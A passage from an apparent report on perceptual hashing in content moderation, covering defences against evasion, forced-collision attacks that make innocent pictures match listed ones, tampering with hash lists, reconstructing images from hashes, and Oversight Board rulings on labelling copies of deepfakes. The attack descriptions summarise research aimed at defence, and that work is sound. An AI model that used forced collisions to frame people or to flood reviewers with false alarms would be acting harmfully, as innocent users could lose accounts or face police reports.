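| ViT2Hash | 100% → 12.0% | 2.3% → 0% | 0.1% → 3.9% |
| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 94.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% |
| CertPHash, PDQ version | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
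| Average | 98.6% → 11.8% | 20.6% → 1.3% | 0.3% → 6.0% |

The averages include the PDQ version of CertPHash, whose perfect scores mean little because it matches everything. Without that version, DualShield still cuts the success rate of white-box attacks from 99.2% to 13.5%. DualShield is less effective against attacks that change the picture more. White-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest size of change, 4.6% at the middle size and 30.8% at the largest. Even the smallest change noticeably degraded the picture.

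The matching threshold probably helped the fingerprints resist evasion. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 20% of the bits to differ for every fingerprint, and a stricter threshold would make evasion easier. They found no false matches among 2,000 unrelated pairs for five of the eight fingerprints, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, which would be far too high for a large list. They leave stronger adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, to future work.

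The last column of the table matters most to a platform where few people attempt evasion. With DualShield, SSCD missed 79% of pictures with a mild crop and 69% with a slight rotation, compared with 2% and 1% without it. On a platform whose copies resembled those in the test, adding DualShield to SSCD would catch more copies than it lost only if more than a quarter of all copies came from black-box attackers. HybridHash lost almost nothing when DualShield was added, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of fingerprint.

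Randomised comparison also takes computing time. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds to compute the smaller DINOv2 descriptor on a graphics processor, so 100 noisy versions of an upload would take 0.2 seconds. At 100 million uploads a day, that would require about 230 graphics processors running continuously. A platform could save time by checking only uploads shortlisted by an ordinary search, but a successful evasion might never reach the shortlist. The platform would also need either the listed picture or many fingerprints of noisy versions made in advance, and most hash lists contain neither.

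### What the certified radius guarantees

DualShield also provides a certified radius, a size of pixel change below which a match is mathematically guaranteed to survive. Once the software has decided that an upload matches, it makes another 5,000 noisy comparisons and counts how many agree. From that count it calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that one noisy comparison gives a match. The radius is

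R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, 0.1 in these tests, and a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. If all 5,000 comparisons agree, p is 0.9986, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.993 and the radius is 0.2993. Seven of the eight fingerprints averaged exactly that, and NeuralHash averaged 0.2987. These averages are nearly identical because 0.2993 is the largest radius that can be proved with 5,000 comparisons at this noise level, so the fingerprints may still differ in strength. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.36.

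The radius measures the total change to a picture. To calculate it, the software squares the change to every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The test pictures were 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 786,432 values, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). If an attacker spread a total change of 0.3 evenly, each value would move by

0.3 / √786,432 = 0.00034

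An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 255 steps, so this change is about 0.09 of one step, which is too small for the file to record. Moving every value by one step would be invisible, but the total change would be about 3.5, more than eleven times the radius. An attacker who stayed within the radius could move only about 5,850 values by one step, or 0.7% of them.

DualShield's guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the invisible ones that defeated learned descriptors in the 2026 benchmark. DualShield often withstood the attacks in Sun and colleagues' tests, the smallest of which were about 130 times the certified radius, but that resistance isn't guaranteed and a better attack could overcome it. CertPHash's guarantee covers much larger changes, up to 8 full steps in each colour value, but only for tiny pictures, and its hash distinguishes poorly between them.

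Neither guarantee covers cropping or rotation. These edits move the picture's content to different pixels, so the total change is very large even when the result looks almost the same. DualShield's certificate also applies to only one pair of pictures at a time, with 99.9% confidence. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by leading users to expect more than a certificate provides. A platform that advertised "certified" matching based on a 0.3 radius would risk misleading users in this way.

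### Who could harden a picture

Hardening works only if somebody treats the picture before it spreads. This could be a photographer, a news agency, or an AI image service that hardens every picture before giving it to the user. They would have to accept visible changes in texture. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, hardened pictures averaged 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.73 for HybridHash.

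There is rarely a chance to harden abusive content against evasion before it spreads. The person who makes an intimate deepfake or a false picture of a mayor has no reason to harden it, and by the time a moderator sees it, other people have already saved the original. The platform could harden the copy it keeps, but an attacker would start from the unhardened original.

The remaining defence, randomised comparison, does much less on its own. It reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 43.8%, but that of black-box attacks only from 20.6% to 18.0%. For SSCD, black-box attacks at the largest size succeeded 98.3% of the time with or without it. A platform should plan around these figures when other people made the content, but they apply only to still images. None of the three defences has a version for video or sound.

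## Forced collisions and attacks on hash lists

Besides disguising a listed file as a new one, an attacker can alter an innocent file until its fingerprint matches an entry on the hash list. This is called a forced collision. The matching system then applies the decision attached to that entry to the innocent file, whether that is a removal, a label or a report to the authorities.

Suppose an opponent of the mayor slightly alters a genuine photograph of a campaign rally so that it matches a listed fake, then posts it. Supporters share the photograph, and the platform labels every copy "altered with AI". Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. If the photograph matched an entry from a list of child abuse images instead, people who had only saved a picture of a rally could lose their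 accounts or have to explain themselves to the police.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe two further uses of forced collisions. An attacker could spread so many altered pictures that the false alarms overwhelm the reviewers. A government that controlled the system could alter pictures popular with its critics and use the matches to identify the people who had saved them. The second use mainly concerns software that scans people's own devices, as Apple planned to do with NeuralHash.

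### What laboratory tests have found

Struppek and colleagues tested forced collisions on NeuralHash with full knowledge of how it worked. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for a list of prohibited images. They then altered 10,000 other photographs and gave about 90% of them a hash identical to that of a dog photograph. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. They could choose a convenient dog photograph to match for each picture, so forcing a match with one particular entry might be harder.

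Kazempourradi and colleagues chose particular list entries as targets in their October 2026 benchmark. An attempt succeeded only if an unrelated picture matched its target more closely than any other of the 98,985 listed images and the match passed the threshold. With a small change to the picture, this worked in 87% of attempts against the winner of the Image Similarity Challenge and 60% against SSCD. The table gives the results for larger changes, next to the share of ordinary edited copies that each method detected.

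| Fingerprint | Edited copies detected | Change allowed, compared with the small one | Forced collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the Image Similarity Challenge | 75.5% | twice as large | 100% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | twice as large | 97% |
| DINOv2 (smaller version) | 61.2% | twice as large | 36% |
| CLIP | 35.6% | twice as large | 5% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | four times as large | 6% |
| ISCC image code | 42.7% | four times as large | 4% |

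The matching thresholds in the forced-collision tests allowed one false match per million comparisons, ten times as many as in the detection tests. A platform with a long hash list would need stricter thresholds, which would make collisions harder to force.

Attackers without inside knowledge did much worse. Madden and colleagues tried to force collisions in PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash using 100 photographs, and every attempt failed. They counted a collision only if the two hashes differed in less than 10% of their bits, or about 25 bits for PDQ, which is slightly stricter than the usual threshold of 31. An earlier study they cite succeeded against PDQ every time, but it allowed 30% of the bits to differ, and a platform using the usual threshold would not match most of those pairs. The earlier study also distorted the pictures more and queried the software about 600,000 times per attack,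 compared with at most 5,000 for Madden and colleagues. Their failures therefore show that forcing a collision is difficult when distortion and queries are limited, but don't prove it impossible.

All of these were laboratory tests on still images, with targets the researchers chose. They don't show how often anyone attempts a forced collision on a working platform, or how well one would work with video or sound.

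### Why tolerant fingerprints are easier to steer

The two best copy detectors in the table were also the easiest to fool. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly the detectors' similarity scores respond to pixel changes. Developers train a copy detector so that a modest edit moves the descriptor only slightly, which is why a cropped copy still matches. But if the descriptor responds gradually and predictably, someone who knows the network can also work out which tiny changes to the image will move it towards a chosen target.

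PDQ responds less smoothly because it reduces each wave strength to a single bit. An evader can break a match by changing any 32 of PDQ's 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, so forcing a collision requires correcting at least 97 of them while leaving nearly all the others unchanged. Each bit also depends on the arrangement of light and dark across the whole picture, which is hard to change without anyone noticing. In the same benchmark, evasion worked against PDQ for 97% of photographs, while a change twice as large forced collisions for only 6%.

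Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 and CLIP are also neural networks and were harder to steer. Avoiding false matches with CLIP required a threshold so strict that it missed most edited copies and probably blocked most forced collisions too. DINOv2's descriptor mainly reflects what a picture shows, so making a picture of one object match a picture of another may take a larger change.

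A defence against evasion could therefore make forced collisions easier, so developers need to test for both. Sun and colleagues designed DualShield only against evasion. They checked how often unrelated pictures matched by accident, but not whether an attacker could force a match. RWTH Aachen, a university involved in CertPHash, says in its announcement *Paper in USENIX Security* that the method is trained to resist both evasion and collision attacks. But CertPHash's PDQ version already matches unrelated photographs, so an attacker would not need to force a collision.

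### Checking a match before acting on it

Human review works better against forced collisions than against many accidental ones. A moderator may struggle to tell apart two versions of the same courtroom template, but can see at once that a campaign rally is not the listed fake. Young and colleagues recommend manual review of possible matches, but warn that it can greatly increase storage costs if the platform must keep a small version of each listed picture for comparison.

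Review is also the best-established defence, since moderation software such as Coop already supports it and Ofcom's draft rules require some review. It most helps users whose content is wrongly matched if it happens before any serious action, such as a suspension or a report to the police.

An attacker can still try to exhaust the reviewers by getting many people to share the altered rally photograph. A platform could avoid most of this work by recording the exact hash of each file a moderator clears, so that identical copies need no further review, but this would not help against thousands of different altered pictures.

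Checking matches with a second perceptual hash can reduce the number of forced collisions that reach a moderator. Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's plan for NeuralHash, in which Apple's servers would have checked matched pictures with a second, independent hash before any employee saw them. Apple meant this hash to reject innocent pictures that someone had altered to match the list. Apple dropped the plan, so the check was never tested on customers' photographs.

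If a platform uses two fingerprints, acting when either one matches catches more evaders but gives an attacker two chances to force a collision. Requiring both to match makes collisions harder to force, but an evader then has to defeat only one. If each fingerprint finds 70% of copies and their failures are independent, the "either" rule finds 91% and the "both" rule finds 49%. A platform could combine the two rules by labelling a post automatically when both fingerprints match and asking a moderator when only one does.

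### Tampering with the list

An attacker who gains control of the hash list can cause false matches without altering any innocent pictures. Young and colleagues include the list in their catalogue of fingerprinting weaknesses and suggest mitigations for each.

| Weakness | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a file to escape a match or force one | Longer hashes computed from finer detail, at a higher cost |
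| Someone alters a harmful file before it enters the list, so that its hash collides with that of an innocent file | Human review of matches |
| Someone adds entries to the list or deletes them | Access controls, logging, detection of intrusions, backups |
| Someone extracts the fingerprint method or the list from an app | Changing the method, disguising the code, running it in a protected part of the device |
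| Someone changes an app so that it sends the wrong hash | Running the software in a protected part of the device |

These are recommendations, not test results. In a summary table, Young and colleagues also rate fingerprints as resistant to forgery, which is hard to reconcile with their own catalogue or with the results for learned descriptors.

Careful vetting of new entries doesn't remove the second weakness in the table, which makes it easy to overlook. Suppose an attacker makes a fake that clearly breaks the rules but has the same hash as a genuine news photograph. The moderator who examines the fake is right to list it, but the platform then starts removing the news photograph. Only someone who looks at the matches will notice.

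A wrongful entry can also be an ordinary picture that someone added by mistake, through hacking or under pressure from a government. Apple, quoted by 9to5Mac, argued that such an entry would have no effect unless someone also told its reviewers which innocent pictures to flag and coerced them into doing so. This is a good answer for child abuse material, because a reviewer can see that a picture of a protest doesn't belong on the list, but a reviewer can't tell as easily whether a political video is fake.

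Apple also planned to let outsiders check the list without seeing its contents. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), the company would have published a root hash, a short code computed from the entire encrypted list, which users could compare with the one on their own device. The comparison would have revealed whether a device had a different list from everyone else's, but not whether the entries belonged there. Apple said an independent auditor would also review the system.

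Deleted entries are harder to notice than wrongful ones, because no user complains when an old fake stops matching. A platform can check its logs for deletions, or regularly submit files that should be on the list and check that they still match.

Vetting is hardest where people submit hashes of their own intimate pictures, because the service is meant to spare them from showing the picture to anyone. Someone could abuse such a service by submitting the hash of an embarrassing but lawful news photograph. Under Ofcom's draft rule for unverified hashes, a moderator would see the news photograph the first time it matched and could reject the entry. People who submitted real intimate pictures still wouldn't have to show them to anyone unless the pictures appeared online.

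### Secret lists and secret methods

Keeping the list secret makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target. Apple planned to compare photographs with an encrypted list that users could not read. Singhi and colleagues propose a system that compares encrypted hashes, so that even a data leak would not expose them. They conclude that this makes collision attacks impossible.

Encrypting the hash list does not necessarily prevent forced collisions. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copies of prohibited material can compute the hashes without seeing the list. Anyone who saved a viral fake video of the mayor could do this if they can run the same hashing method. Encryption is more useful for protecting the privacy of people whose pictures are on the list.

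Companies also restrict access to the method itself. Microsoft restricts access to PhotoDNA, but the method has not stayed secret. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) notes that investigators had uncovered a likely description of PhotoDNA by 2014 and that a working copy leaked in 2021.

### What a hash reveals about a picture

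Hawkes and colleagues studied the separate danger that someone who obtains a hash might reconstruct part of the original picture. Their main example was Take It Down, a service that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs for people who appear in nude or sexual pictures taken before they turned 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash, and the service shares only the hash with platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. Its website assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

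To test this, Hawkes and colleagues used inexpensive hardware to train an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes. Given the hash of a new portrait, the generator produced an approximate face, often with the right hair colour, hair length and face shape and some of the background. The method worked to some extent for PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler hash, perhaps best for PhotoDNA. The researchers wrote to the Center twice in 2023 to say that its assurance was wrong, but they received no reply and the website did not change.

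The reconstructions are weaker evidence than they look, because a generator trained only on portraits will produce a plausible face from almost any hash. Part of the resemblance may therefore come from its training. When Hawkes and colleagues hashed the pictures rebuilt from PDQ, the new hashes agreed with the originals on 54.8% of their bits on average. Two random hashes would agree on about half, yet Hawkes and colleagues treat even 50% agreement as having correctly recovered half of the picture's features.

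Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in a similar experiment. Reconstruction failed on a collection of varied photographs. It had some success with faces, but only for PhotoDNA, and even then they could not recognise the person from the results. Neither study tested intimate pictures or whether people could recognise someone they knew from a reconstruction.

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the leak without relying on anyone's impression of a face. They rebuilt small versions of 5,000 product photographs from their fingerprints and used each one to search for its original. The search found the right photograph 0.2% of the time for PDQ and 1.7% for DINOv2's longer descriptor, compared with 0.02% by chance. A fingerprint therefore contains some information about the picture, but rarely enough to identify it.

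Struppek and colleagues trained software to predict which of 1,000 categories a picture's subject belonged to, using only its NeuralHash. It was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. One such prediction is nearly worthless, but an attacker with thousands of hashes from one person might get a rough idea of what that person photographs.

### Protecting people who submit hashes

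Scrambling each fingerprint with a secret key can limit the damage from a leak. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a keyed, 256-bit version of DINOv2. An attacker with the wrong key could reconstruct only an average image and did no better than chance at finding originals, while one with the right key succeeded 0.8% of the time. The keyed version detected 51.9% of edited copies, compared with 61.2% for the full descriptor. A service would also have to give the key to every platform that computed its own fingerprints, and the key could leak from any of them.

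Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some bits at random instead. Flipping 10% made reconstructed faces noticeably different from the originals. For PDQ, however, this would use about 26 of the 31 bits by which two matching hashes may differ, leaving very little room for ordinary edits.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, an encrypted comparison that would reveal to a platform only the reported hashes that match pictures it already holds. They had not yet built a version suited to comparing a few reported pictures with the billions that platforms store.

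Until such protection exists, they advise people to submit a hash only if a picture is already online or they have serious reason to expect someone to upload it to a participating platform soon. That advice still supports submitting a hash when a blackmailer is threatening to post a teenager's picture. The blackmailer already has the picture, and a leaked hash would give a stranger at most a rough approximation of it. The case for waiting is stronger when nobody else has the picture, because the hash would then be the first trace of it to leave the person's device.

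## Whether every copy should get the same decision

A platform with an accurate matching system and a clean hash list still has to decide whether every copy deserves the treatment that the first one got. The case for treating them all alike rests on four premises:

1. The posts contain the same media.
2. The same media creates the same risk wherever it appears.
3. Posts that create the same risk should get the same action.
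4. The decision about the first post was right.

People who make this argument usually leave out the last premise, which matters because matching repeats wrong decisions as reliably as right ones. The Oversight Board has ruled on Meta cases that test each of the four premises.

### The election audio in Iraqi Kurdistan

In October 2024, less than two weeks before parliamentary elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet affiliated with one of the region's two main parties posted a two-minute audio clip on Facebook. In it, two leading politicians from the rival party seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The caption called the clip a "recorded conversation" about their "sinister plans". The post drew about 200,000 views. Two users reported it, but Meta closed both reports without review, according to the Oversight Board's June 2025 decision, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi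 Kurdistan*.

Meta had meanwhile found the same audio in three other posts, on pages belonging to the same outlet and to its party. Together they had more than 1.5 million views. Meta consulted a news organisation outside the region and one of its Trusted Partners, a network of NGOs and researchers. They pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the ratings of AI-detection tools. Meta then labelled the three posts as possibly "digitally created or altered to seem real", but did not label the fourth.

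Meta explained that if it labelled every post containing the audio, it would also label posts that debunked or condemned the clip, which could confuse users. This is a reason to be careful with automatic labelling, but it doesn't justify leaving the fourth post unlabelled, because that post presented the recording as genuine. The outlet told the Board that it had shared the clip as a news item without comment, but even if so, it wasn't debunking the clip.

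The Oversight Board called Meta's failure to label every copy "incoherent and unjustifiable". It argued that when only some copies carry a label, people may assume that the others are trustworthy. Some users commented on the outlet's unlabelled post as if the audio were real, but their comments don't show that labels on other copies made them more likely to believe it. The Board's stronger argument was that Meta had no evidence for its own fear of confusion. After an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, Meta had also committed to labelling all identical instances of manipulated media.

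Differences in reach don't justify the gap either. The unlabelled post accounted for about 12% of the views on the four posts. One of Meta's systems flagged it as likely to spread, but Meta closed the alert because the post was not spreading fast enough to go to a reviewer. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but once Meta had judged the audio, applying the same label to another copy would have required very little extra work.

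Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify AI-generated content only in still images and relied on uploaders to disclose synthetic video and audio. Finding copies of a clip that people have already judged is easier, and audio fingerprints do it well unless someone has changed the pitch or speed.

### When a caption says the clip is fake

In its reply to the ruling, updated in August 2025 and also titled *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), Meta wrote that it had changed its practice and now considers adding media to a bank when it applies a high-risk label. The label can then spread to identical copies, except those that people share to condemn or debunk the media. For example, Meta would not necessarily label a post in which a user reposts an AI-generated video of a world leader with the comment "this video is clearly AI and false", because the comment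 makes the video much less likely to deceive anyone.

The Oversight Board had asked Meta to go further, by labelling all content with the same manipulated media and showing that it had a clear process for finding it. Meta promised only to "consider" listing the media and to cover only identical copies, but it declared the recommendation complete. It also didn't explain how it would recognise a debunking post, since a moderator or a separate text classifier would have to check the caption.

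For a label that only describes the media, the Board's simpler rule seems better. If a fact-checker posts the fabricated mayor video under the heading "This is fake", a label reading "altered with AI" repeats the heading but does little harm, and it may help people who watch the video without reading the heading. But if Meta mistakes a hoax for a debunk and leaves the label off, the hoax keeps deceiving people.

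The label could still discourage people from sharing the fact-checker's debunk, because Meta may show a warning to anyone who tries to share a post with a high-risk label. Meta does not otherwise reduce the post's distribution, and the Board relied on this when it called for labels on every copy. If a label also lowered posts in people's feeds, fact-checkers would lose part of their audience, and an exception for them would matter much more.

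### The same claim in a slightly different video

In March 2025, after the arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, videos spread on Facebook that seemed to show a rally for him in the Netherlands. The footage came from a protest in Serbia, and somebody had added chants of "Duterte!" Meta's fact-checking partners rated several of the videos false, but the rating did not extend to a version with about 100,000 views that also had a patriotic song in the background. The Oversight Board examined why in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*.

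When fact-checkers rate a post, they tell Meta whether the falsehood is in the picture, the sound, the caption or a combination. If the video is false by itself, Meta applies the rating to every post with the same or nearly the same video. If the video is false only in combination with its caption, Meta applies the rating only to posts that have both. This partly solves the problem of rating posts that debunk the video, because a fact-checker would write a different caption from the hoaxer's. But another hoaxer who rewrites the caption will also avoid the rating.

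Meta treats a post as near-identical if it has "minor variations in formatting or overlay text" and makes the same debunked claim. Software can measure how much the media has changed, but judging whether two versions make the same claim is much harder to automate. Meta considered the Duterte video outside the definition because of the song and differences in captions. The Board disagreed because none of these changes affected what was misleading about the video.

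The Board nevertheless accepted that Meta's systems might be unable to make this judgment at scale. If software ignored differences in sound, it could apply the rating to a version in which a narrator explains that the footage is fake. The Board therefore recommended a separate queue where fact-checkers could find posts that resemble ones they have rated but fall outside Meta's definition.

This approach would act automatically on close matches and send looser ones to human reviewers, who are already overloaded. Meta sent the Duterte video to its existing queue, but nobody rated it, and posts drop out after seven days. A second queue will help only if fact-checkers can clear it faster. They probably can, since recognising a claim they have already investigated takes less work than investigating a new one.

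### The Haifa video

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, Israel. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), published when the Board took up the case, acknowledges that the Facebook video appeared to be the same as one fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated.

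On 10 March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta should have labelled the video, according to its article *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. The Board's decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, suggests that a line of text added to the picture might have stopped a fact-checker's rating from spreading to this version. The Board also found several other versions and screenshots on Meta's platforms weeks later. Meta had treated them consistently, but only by failing to label any of them.

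Hash-matching could not have helped, because Meta had not made a decision to copy. The company has three labels for synthetic media:

| Label | When Meta applies it |
|---|---|
| AI Info | Automatically, if an image's metadata indicates AI or the uploader discloses it |
| High Risk | After an in-house team finds that the media was probably altered and could seriously mislead the public on an important matter |
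| High Risk AI | As for High Risk, but with reliable signs that someone used AI |

Only Meta's in-house policy team can apply either of the high-risk labels, and posts rarely reach it. The Oversight Board recommended new ways for automated systems and ordinary reviewers to send posts to that team, so that Meta could use the labels much more often. Unless Meta uses them more often, most synthetic media will never receive a first label that software could apply to copies.

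Meta also argued that its team examined the Haifa video too late for a label to be relevant. It had given a similar reason for not labelling the Duterte video, which was more than two months old and no longer spreading. These arguments give reason to doubt that the same media always creates the same risk. A fake announcement about tomorrow's election is more dangerous today than it will be next month. But old videos can spread again when a similar event occurs, so a platform that has already judged one has good reason to keep its fingerprint, even if it no longer searches old posts for copies.

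Some Board members wanted high-risk labels to come with reduced distribution or removal from recommendations, at least during armed conflicts. These measures would limit a fake's audience more than a label alone, but if Meta applied them to every copy, they would also limit the audience for posts debunking the fake. It would then be worth reading captions to exempt those posts, even though that exception seemed unnecessary for a label that only informs viewers.

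### Recording the reason for a decision

After questions from the Board, Meta investigated the page behind the Haifa post and disabled three accounts that ran it for breaking its rules on fake identities, engagement abuse and accounts linked to a disabled one. The video disappeared along with the page. Because this decision was about the accounts rather than the video, it should not be applied to other copies. If the platform had recorded "removed" beside the video's fingerprint, software might have deleted a news report that used the same footage.

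A platform can also treat copies of the same video differently when different rules apply to them. BOOM's *Oversight Board Slams Meta For Letting Celebrity Deepfakes Slip Through* describes an AI-generated video in which the footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to endorse an online game. Meta removed an advertisement containing the video under its rule on unacceptable business practices, but did not remove the original post until later. A stricter rule for advertisements can be reasonable, since the platform takes money to show them, but the false endorsement was in the video itself and could mislead people in either format.

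A useful entry in a hash list would therefore include the rule that the media broke, the part that broke it, and whether the decision depended on anything outside the file. Software could then automatically apply decisions that depended only on the file and send other matches to a moderator.

### Images that no caption can excuse

The argument for treating every copy alike is strongest for intimate deepfakes. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the Oversight Board considered two AI-generated nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one, and found that Meta had to remove both. A label can correct a false belief, but it would not be enough here, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, even if everyone knows they are fake. A person who reposts such an image to condemn it still exposes the woman again.

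Meta had treated the two images differently. Its experts had already removed an identical copy of the American image and added it to a bank, so software removed the new post automatically. The Indian image stayed on Instagram. Meta automatically closed a user's report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the appeal. It removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and added it to a bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

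Meta said that press reports had alerted it to the spread of the American image, but that there had been no such reports about the Indian one. It also said that its internal teams must generally approve additions to its banks, because a mistaken entry can cause many wrongful removals. That caution is reasonable, but it means that a victim's protection can depend on whether journalists write about her. The Oversight Board warned that relying on press reports would not help private individuals, who must otherwise find and report every copy themselves.

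The Board returned to this problem in June 2026, in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. An Instagram user had posted a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman in which her underwear was visible in a few frames. A friend reported that the woman had not consented. The woman, who had already closed her account, did not report the video herself. Meta left it up for adults, saying that without a report from her it had no indication that she was a real person.

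Meta normally looks for signs that the person did not consent, such as a report from that person, a vengeful caption, or confirmation from the police or the press. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the people who can get the police or the press involved are mostly public figures. The Oversight Board found that Meta should treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as non-consensual by default. It also recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report such content for them.

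The default would also make hash-matching more useful. If a moderator removes a post because of its vengeful caption, that decision doesn't establish that a copy without the caption breaks the rule. The same finding applies to every copy if it is enough that the video is an AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person. The Board acknowledged in 2024 that such a presumption would occasionally mean removing an image made with consent.

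Uploaders don't all deserve the same penalty, even when every copy should come down. Meta had set up the bank for the American image to remove copies without giving their uploaders a strike, a recorded violation that can lead to account restrictions. Some people share an image without knowing that it is synthetic or that its subject objects. But an Indian charity that helps victims told the Oversight Board that offenders often post from two accounts and, when they lose one, continue with the other. The Board asked Meta to reconsider strikes, since users could now appeal in some circumstances. A platform could also remove every copy automatically and save strikes for people who continue after a warning.

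### The deepfake of a UK politician

Most political fakes are harder to judge than intimate ones. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say she welcomed refugees even if they committed rape. She had never said this. She and another person reported the video, but Meta did not send it to a human reviewer.

The Oversight Board took up the case on 21 May 2026. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. It said its rule against unwanted manipulated imagery did not protect adult public figures, and that the video made a claim about only some refugees. Meta also thought the video was meant as comedy and so was unlikely to seriously deceive people. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reported that Meta had also cited the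 post's low engagement.

On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority found that it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, while a minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions. If the video had not been hate speech, a majority would have favoured a "High Risk AI" label, one minority would have preferred the milder "AI Info" label, and another would still have removed the video.

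Meta and the Board's members supported four different treatments of one short video: no action, a mild label, a strong label and removal. Hash-matching could have applied any of these to every copy. Consistent enforcement therefore gives the people who make the first decision far more influence, but it doesn't make a disputed decision more likely to be right.

The ruling does not automatically determine what happens to other copies. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) covers a companion case, decided the same day, about an altered interview with a young campaigner. In it, Meta promises to carry out the Board's decision within seven days and, where technically and operationally possible, to also act on content that is "identical and in the same context". Under the same approach, Meta could remove other copies of the councillor's video but leave up a news report that shows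 the video to expose it.

The Board also called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had 60 days to respond to the recommendations but did not have to adopt them. In the councillor's case, the Board wanted Meta to use high-risk labels in more situations, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, penalise repeat offenders more heavily and publish data on when it applies labels.

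### Labels, removals and exceptions

The cases suggest that a platform should ask how the media causes harm before it decides whether to treat every copy alike.

| Media | Main source of harm | Does a debunking caption remove the harm? | Reasonable treatment of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdish election audio | People believe it | Mostly | Label all of them |
| Intimate deepfakes | People see and share them | No | Remove all of them |
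| Video of the UK councillor | People believe it, and it attacks refugees | Partly | Remove most, but review copies in news reports or criticism |

Labels are easier to apply to every copy than removal is, because an unnecessary label does limited damage. The post stays up, and readers can still judge it for themselves. Removing every copy would also delete posts in which fact-checkers show the fake to explain it, so if context can excuse a copy, someone needs to check the context before removal.

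In *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), the Oversight Board faced the same problem with removals under Meta's rule on violence and incitement. It upheld the removal of the post under review, but the decision also includes the view that it was disproportionate to act on posts regardless of whether they qualified for exceptions for raising awareness or condemning violence. Meta had left the awareness-raising exception out of the public version of its rule. Users who don't know about an exception can't write their captions to show that it applies, and may decide not to post at all.

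Checking context takes time, and a violent or deceptive video can spread widely while its copies wait for review. During an emergency, a platform could remove copies automatically for a few days and review them afterwards. This would be hard on journalists, whose reports matter most in those days, so the platform could exempt established news organisations from automatic removal. But it would have to choose them carefully, because the outlet in the Kurdish case and the page that posted the Haifa video both called themselves news sources.

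### How one mistaken entry spread

In September 2020, a Colombian user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank of material linked to criminal organisations, although it did not break any rule. Software then removed copies across the platform. The Oversight Board used the case to examine how one reviewer's mistake can affect many posts.

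Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, but this safeguard did not prevent the error. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%) of those appeals. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five who lost. Meta first upheld that removal under a different rule, and later admitted that both reasons were wrong.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The many successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the company still had not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the resulting strikes and account restrictions. It did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals account for only part of the damage.

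Meta could have caught the mistake after far fewer appeals by reviewing any entry once five appeals in a row had succeeded. At the cartoon's success rate, the first five appeals would have triggered a review about 89% of the time. The rule would rarely have triggered a review of a correct entry. If 10% of appeals against a correct entry succeed, and the results are independent, the chance that the first five all succeed is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

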